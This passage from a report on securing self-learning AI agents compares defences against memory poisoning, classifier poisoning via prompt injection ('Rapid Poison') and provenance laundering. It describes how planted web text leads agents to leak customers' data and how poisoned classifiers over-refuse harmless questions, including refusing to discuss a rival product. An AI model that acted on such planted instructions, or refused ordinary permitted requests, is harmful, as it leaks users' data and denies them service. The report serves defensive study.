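As with SED, it was easier to make the defence too strict than to get past it. The increase of 4.6 percentage points for an attacker without direct access is much smaller than the 64 points that SED's users lost, but this doesn't show that Membrane is more robust, because the studies measured different requests. Choi and colleagues measured refusals across many kinds of harmless request, while Noor and Jiang measured only requests that resembled the attack.

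Giving unvetted entries less weight worked because Membrane could identify them. The same weighting would help less against the attack on SED, where the defence's own learning process produced the broad rule.

Pairs also don't prevent false refusals from rising as a defence learns from attacks. When Choi and colleagues let Membrane learn from 12 streams of unfamiliar attacks, each mixed with harmless requests, false refusals rose in 11 of them. In the worst case, they rose from 5.1% to 17.0%, while the share of harmful requests that got through fell from 73.9% to 34.5%. Operators should know about this trade-off, though they may well accept it.

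### Classifiers retrained on new attacks

Operators can read SED's rules and delete any bad ones they find, but other safeguards learn by changing weights. In a method called Rapid Response, a language model writes variations of a newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules), and the developer retrains a classifier on them to recognise similar attacks. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic uses this method in its safeguards.

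The attacker submits a working jailbreak containing a prompt injection aimed at the model that writes the variations. That model produces harmless questions of a kind the attacker has chosen, and the classifier learns to treat them as attacks. In the experiments, 18 such jailbreaks were enough to poison about 1% of a 6,000-example training set.

The classifier then blocked 100% of harmless multiple-choice questions when these were the target, and 98% of questions about professional law. Across five targeted subjects it blocked an average of 77.8%, compared with 4.7% for other subjects. When the attack targeted requests that mentioned ChatGPT, the classifier blocked 98% of them but only 19% of those that mentioned Claude, so a company could use this method to make an assistant refuse to discuss a rival. Without poisoning, false alarms were close to zero. Huang and colleagues say a developer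 facing many false alarms may have to make the classifier less strict, which would let more real attacks through. They also found that poisoning can directly cause the classifier to miss real attacks.

Screening the submitted jailbreaks helped, but the screening model missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones. To get 18 past it, an attacker would have to submit about 175. Replacing the model that writes the variations with one trained to resist prompt injection worked better, cutting false alarms on legal questions from 98% to 0%. Resistance to injection stopped this attack, as it did the attack on SED. Huang and colleagues caution that they used fixed, handwritten injections and that an attacker who adapts to the defence could do better.

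The researchers ran these experiments on their own copy of the process, with Meta's LlamaGuard 4 as the classifier and Google's Gemini models writing the variations, so the results don't show how a company's production system would respond. Before publication, they informed the parties they thought the attack might affect and received approval to publish.

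## Who may approve a lasting change

SED's overly broad rule took effect without anyone at the operator reading it. In most of the earlier changes, too, software stored a note, wrote a skill or adjusted weights without anyone with authority deciding on that particular change. Du calls the question of who decides what an agent stores, retrieves and discards perhaps the most consequential and least discussed part of memory design. Du's answers are kinds of software, such as fixed rules or a model that manages its own memory. Du leaves open which people should be able to approve or reject a change, which depends largely on whom the change will affect.

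### Three scopes

A user has the best claim to decide what a personal assistant remembers about her. She knows whether a note is true, and she lives with the results if it is wrong. If companies could write notes she hasn't approved, as the companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons tried to do, the assistant would put their interests ahead of hers. But her authority covers only facts about herself and how she wants to be treated. The kitchen appliance shop can let a customer ban phone calls, but she has no authority to approve a note that grants her refunds without a receipt, even in her private memory, because the shop would pay for them. Users may also approve things that harm them, as the gameable users did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, so a developer has reason to keep some limits that users can't remove.

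The second scope is memory or skills that an organisation shares. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) argues that the organisation should own and govern what its agents accumulate, on hardware it controls. The paper promotes a system built for this purpose, but the organisation does have a strong claim because it must answer for what its agents do. It still has to choose who inside it decides. The manager responsible for refunds is a better judge of a refund rule than the technician who runs the database. Employees and customers also have claims over records about themselves. *GateMem* (2026) tests whether agents with shared memory can help the people entitled to information, withhold it from others and stop using what someone has asked them to forget. It concludes that current agents are far from reliable enough for this.

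The third scope is shared weights, which only the developer can change and which affect everyone who uses the model. The argument against letting one user's choices reach others is that the others never agreed to them, usually can't see them and can't undo them. Someone who wants praise for her poems can have that as a private preference, but training it into the weights imposes it on other users. The developer also has its own interests, such as keeping people on the product, so users have a fair claim to some influence, including through the kind of collective action that Hardt and colleagues defend.

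The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that users, operators and auditors should be able to start or reopen a recovery by challenging what an agent has stored. This matters most for people who had no part in approving the change.

### Separate stores and content screening

Giving each user a separate store keeps one user's notes from reaching another user. But a web page can still plant a note in the store of the user whose agent reads it. Separate stores also lose the modest gains that Hu and colleagues found when agents shared experience.

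Screening text before storage fails against plain falsehoods. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added false statements to the memories used in LongMemEval, a test of long-term recall. These were ordinary sentences, such as one giving the wrong number of Spotify playlists, and they made up 1.2% of the stored text. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%, and a four-stage filter rejected none of the 360 false memories.

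Screening also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four defences on ordinary conversations. One of them, a model that judged each memory as the agent retrieved it, withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. A reviewer who examined 50 of these rejections found a reason in the text for only two. Accuracy did not change detectably, but the test could have missed a loss of a few points. Running all four defences together used 4.5% more tokens. Bhowmik also included a check that blocked anything the user hadn't written, but it never fired because the software treated every message in the dataset as the user's own. The study therefore doesn't show how this check would affect an agent that reads web pages.

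### Permission by source

A memory's source can determine what the agent may do with it. Nobody has to judge whether the text looks malicious under such a rule, but the software has to keep track of the source when a model rewrites the text. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this goes wrong. A web page tells agents to resume a certain workflow, the agent summarises the page, and the stored note says that the user has such a workflow. In one test with a small Qwen model, only 8.3% of attacks succeeded in the later task, but 99.0% of the memories misrepresented outside text as the user's own history.

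Their defence, a memory firewall, stores the source in a separate field that the model can't edit. It ranks sources from unknown and external, through trusted tools and the user's history, up to what the user has confirmed and what the system itself supplies. A claim that draws on several sources gets the rank of the lowest:

authority(claim) ≤ min(authority of each source that supports it)

Before the agent acts, fixed software compares this rank with the risk of the action. An external source is enough to authorize reading something. Purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects need the user's recorded confirmation.

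When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the memories, 93.3% of attacks succeeded without a defence. A content filter reduced this to 20% but blocked half of the legitimate actions. The firewall stopped all 30 attacks and allowed all 12 legitimate actions. When Xu and colleagues kept the risk check but removed the reliable source records, the firewall still stopped every attack, but only by blocking every legitimate action as well.

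*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a similar rule with another way for outside information to gain authority. The agent may act on the information if two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as an internal register and a bank, or if the user authorises that specific action. Two copies of a web page don't count as independent sources. Louck compared five approaches on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the attacks were disguised by passing through the agent's own summary, coming back from a trusted tool or appearing in several planted sources.

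| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Unconfirmed legitimate actions carried out without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Tracing how a memory arose | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Controls within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Authority fixed by source | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All five approaches allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. The remaining drawback, shown in the last column, is that the user has to confirm an action based only on outside information. Without the two-source route, the agent completed 77% of tasks, down from 96%.

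The zero success rates for attacks follow largely from the design, since a gate that refuses every unconfirmed action based on outside information can't let such an attack through. They also depend on correct labels. When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the source labels, the firewall still stopped every attack but allowed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Neither study covers memory shared by several users, where it is hardest to decide whose confirmation counts.

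These gates control actions and don't stop a false memory from affecting an answer. Karunanidhi tried to protect answers by ranking memories on a sum of two terms, their similarity to the question and a bonus for trusted sources. At the original setting, the bonus could offset a difference in similarity of at most 0.175. The attacker had gained 0.32 by phrasing the false statements like the questions, so the bonus had no measurable effect. A larger bonus raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0% in a test where most outside content was harmless. But similarity has a weight of 0.45 in the score and the larger bonus was worth 0.245, so an outside memory now needed a lead of

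0.245 / 0.45 ≈ 0.54

to outrank a trusted one. When the correct answers themselves came from outside, none survived the ranking, and accuracy fell to 4.2%. An agent that has to learn from web pages can't simply push them to the bottom of the list.

### Deleting what grew from a note

Someone who deletes a planted note also needs to remove whatever the agent has made from it. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) tested an agent whose memory software wrote 967 new memories from 2,795 conversation turns and can write further memories from those. The paper also found that Mem0 2.2.1 copies a deleted memory's text into a history table.

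Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, gave an agent a secret code, had the software summarise its memory, and deleted the original message. When asked once, a small Qwen model then revealed the code in about two thirds of cases, and never when the agent had not received it. The summaries repeated the original text word for word, so the code was certain to survive in them. In a harder test, the memory kept only separate parts of the code and a public rule for joining them, and three small models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. Deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the message reduced recovery to zero. The researchers had a complete record of which summaries drew on it, but few real systems will have one.

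With such a record, the software can follow the links forward to find every affected item. The affected items are the deleted ones and everything made from them, directly or through intermediate items. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes them all out of use at once, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items in use.

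| Items successfully rebuilt, as a share of those considered for repair | After deleting the source | After correcting the source |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-use tasks (ToolBench) | 22.4% | 45.1% |
| Long tasks with memory (MemoryArena) | 5.1% | 33.1% |

An honest user who deletes one message may therefore lose most of what the agent built on it, including parts that came from other messages. Trying every possible repair would have helped only a little (24.6% and 5.5% after a deletion). Correcting a source preserves more than deleting it, so an operator who knows the right fact should supply it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) recommends putting summaries in the context window selectively, so that fewer later messages depend on them.

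### Approval, delay and testing

Unlike a filter, a person can check a fact against the world. But approval only helps if that person sees the exact change. Rehberger's attack on Gemini showed that an agent can mistake a "yes" meant for something else for approval. Louck therefore ties each authorisation to one tool, recipient and amount, and makes it valid only once. People who have to confirm dozens of changes a day will probably stop reading them, though Xu and colleagues did not measure this fatigue. It makes sense to require approval only for changes that can move money, disclose data or reach other users.

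Delayed adoption holds back a new note or skill for a while so that a contradiction or complaint can arrive before the change takes effect. It works best where someone will notice the error soon. If no request touches on a false memory during the delay, waiting won't expose it. Meanwhile, honest users have to repeat themselves or put up with a known fault, and there is little evidence on how much the delay improves security.

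Testing before release suits weights and skills better than private notes, because a developer can run a new version on prepared tasks but can't test every note for every user. Cursor's test suites and the broadness check for SED's rules are examples of such testing. These tests miss whatever their tasks don't cover, and they delay good changes as well as bad ones.

### Rollback

Rollback returns an agent to an earlier state, which requires a copy saved before the attack. It also discards legitimate changes made since, as OpenAI's return to the old GPT-4o did. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any rollback mechanism.

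Restoring an agent's stored state may not repair the task in progress. In one case in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), three planted memories supported the same wrong answer. Deleting all three did not correct it, because the agent had already used them in earlier steps, and the software had to rerun those steps. But *Always-On Agents* warns that a restored agent may send a payment twice when it reruns steps, unless the system has recorded that the first payment went out.

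The operator also has to know which entries to remove. *memorywire* (2026), which presents a format for exchanging agent memories, tested several ways to recover from 30 planted hostile entries. The score combines how much poison is gone, how much useful memory remains and whether the poison returns. Doing nothing scores zero, as does wiping everything. Content detectors scored 0.036. Records of where entries came from were the most useful aid measured, though the benchmark is the paper's own and the format it presents keeps such records.

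### Watching for coordinated feedback

Ratings and other reactions need a different check because each one may look honest. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes manipulation of feedback channels among the threats operators should log. It is a position paper, and monitors remain largely untested against organised raters.

A monitor should count reactions by subject as well as in total. Suppose code that uses an obscure library normally gets five reactions a day, and one day it gets 60, nearly all in favour of the same function. The total for a product like Cursor would hardly change, but the count for that library would be twelve times its usual level. The developer could leave these reactions out of training until someone had reviewed them. A new version of the library could cause the same jump, and the review would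 then delay an improvement for honest programmers. Attackers could also avoid detection by spreading their reactions over months.

Chen and colleagues found that three matching records were enough to plant a behaviour in a shared skill. To address this, they explored a gate that checks how varied a behaviour's sources are before adding it to the skill. Someone with several accounts can still imitate variety, so the gate is only as reliable as the operator's checks on who owns each account.

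### One note on its way to becoming a skill

Suppose a repair website lists a new email address for claims on one brand of kettle, but the address belongs to an attacker. The shop's agent reads this while helping a customer and saves the address in its shared memory. It sends several other customers' order details there, and the extraction step then writes a warranty skill that contains the address. To judge the drawbacks of each safeguard, we can consider the case where the brand really has changed its address and customers need the new one.

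| Safeguard | Where it acts | Effect on the false address | Cost if the address is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | When the agent saves the note | It stays with one customer, unless the agent reads the page again for another | The agent has to look it up for each customer |
| Permission by source | When the agent tries to send order details | The agent can mention the address but can't write to it | The first customer waits for a confirmation |
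| Approval by a person | Before the note enters shared memory or a skill | A careful employee checks with the manufacturer and rejects it | Staff time, and a wait for customers |
| Delayed adoption | Between the note and the skill | A complaint may arrive in time | Claims go to the old address for longer |
| Testing before release | Before the skill goes live | A trial order may show data going to an unknown recipient | The test may flag the new address too |
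| Linked deletion | After discovery | The software removes the note, its copies and the skill | A mistaken report removes a useful skill |
| Rollback | After discovery | The old skill returns, but the emails are gone | Other recent lessons disappear too |
| Feedback monitoring | Before training on ratings | It reacts only if ratings are part of the attack | Usually none |

Permission by source is the most effective safeguard here because it acts before any data leaves the shop. It would also take little effort, since an employee could confirm the address once for everyone. The customer should not be the one to confirm it, because she can agree to send her own details but not other people's. An extraction step that accepts only users' own words as evidence, as in one mode that Ying and colleagues tested, would keep the false address out of the skill, but it would also keep out a genuine address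 that the agent had found online.

### What existing rules cover

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems the law classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, those that keep learning after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence their future inputs. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against a group of applicants and then retrains on its own decisions. An agent that extracts skills from its own past work could have the same problem.

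The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, outputs or performance, and it names data poisoning, the manipulation of training data. A note planted in memory may not count as training data, but it alters the system's outputs, so the broader wording about outputs seems to cover it. It is less clear whether someone who misuses a rating button counts as unauthorised, since the developer invited that person to press it.

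These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The first date would apply to an agent that screens job applicants. The appliance shop's support agent and a general coding assistant would normally not be high-risk.

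The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device's software in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which states what it intends to change, how it will develop and test each change, and what risks the changes bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. This suits a developer that releases tested versions of a model. It is harder to apply to an agent whose memory changes with every conversation, though a plan could limit which kinds of notes may affect the device's behaviour. The plans cover only medical devices, so they generally wouldn't cover an office assistant in a hospital.

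Two security catalogues cover agents with persistent memory in any field. The security organisation OWASP lists memory and context poisoning among the ten main risks for agentic applications. MITRE ATLAS, which covers attack techniques against AI systems, lists context poisoning of agents, with memory poisoning as one variant. Both catalogues are voluntary. They help operators recognise and describe an attack, but they don't give customers or employees a right to approve what the agent learns.
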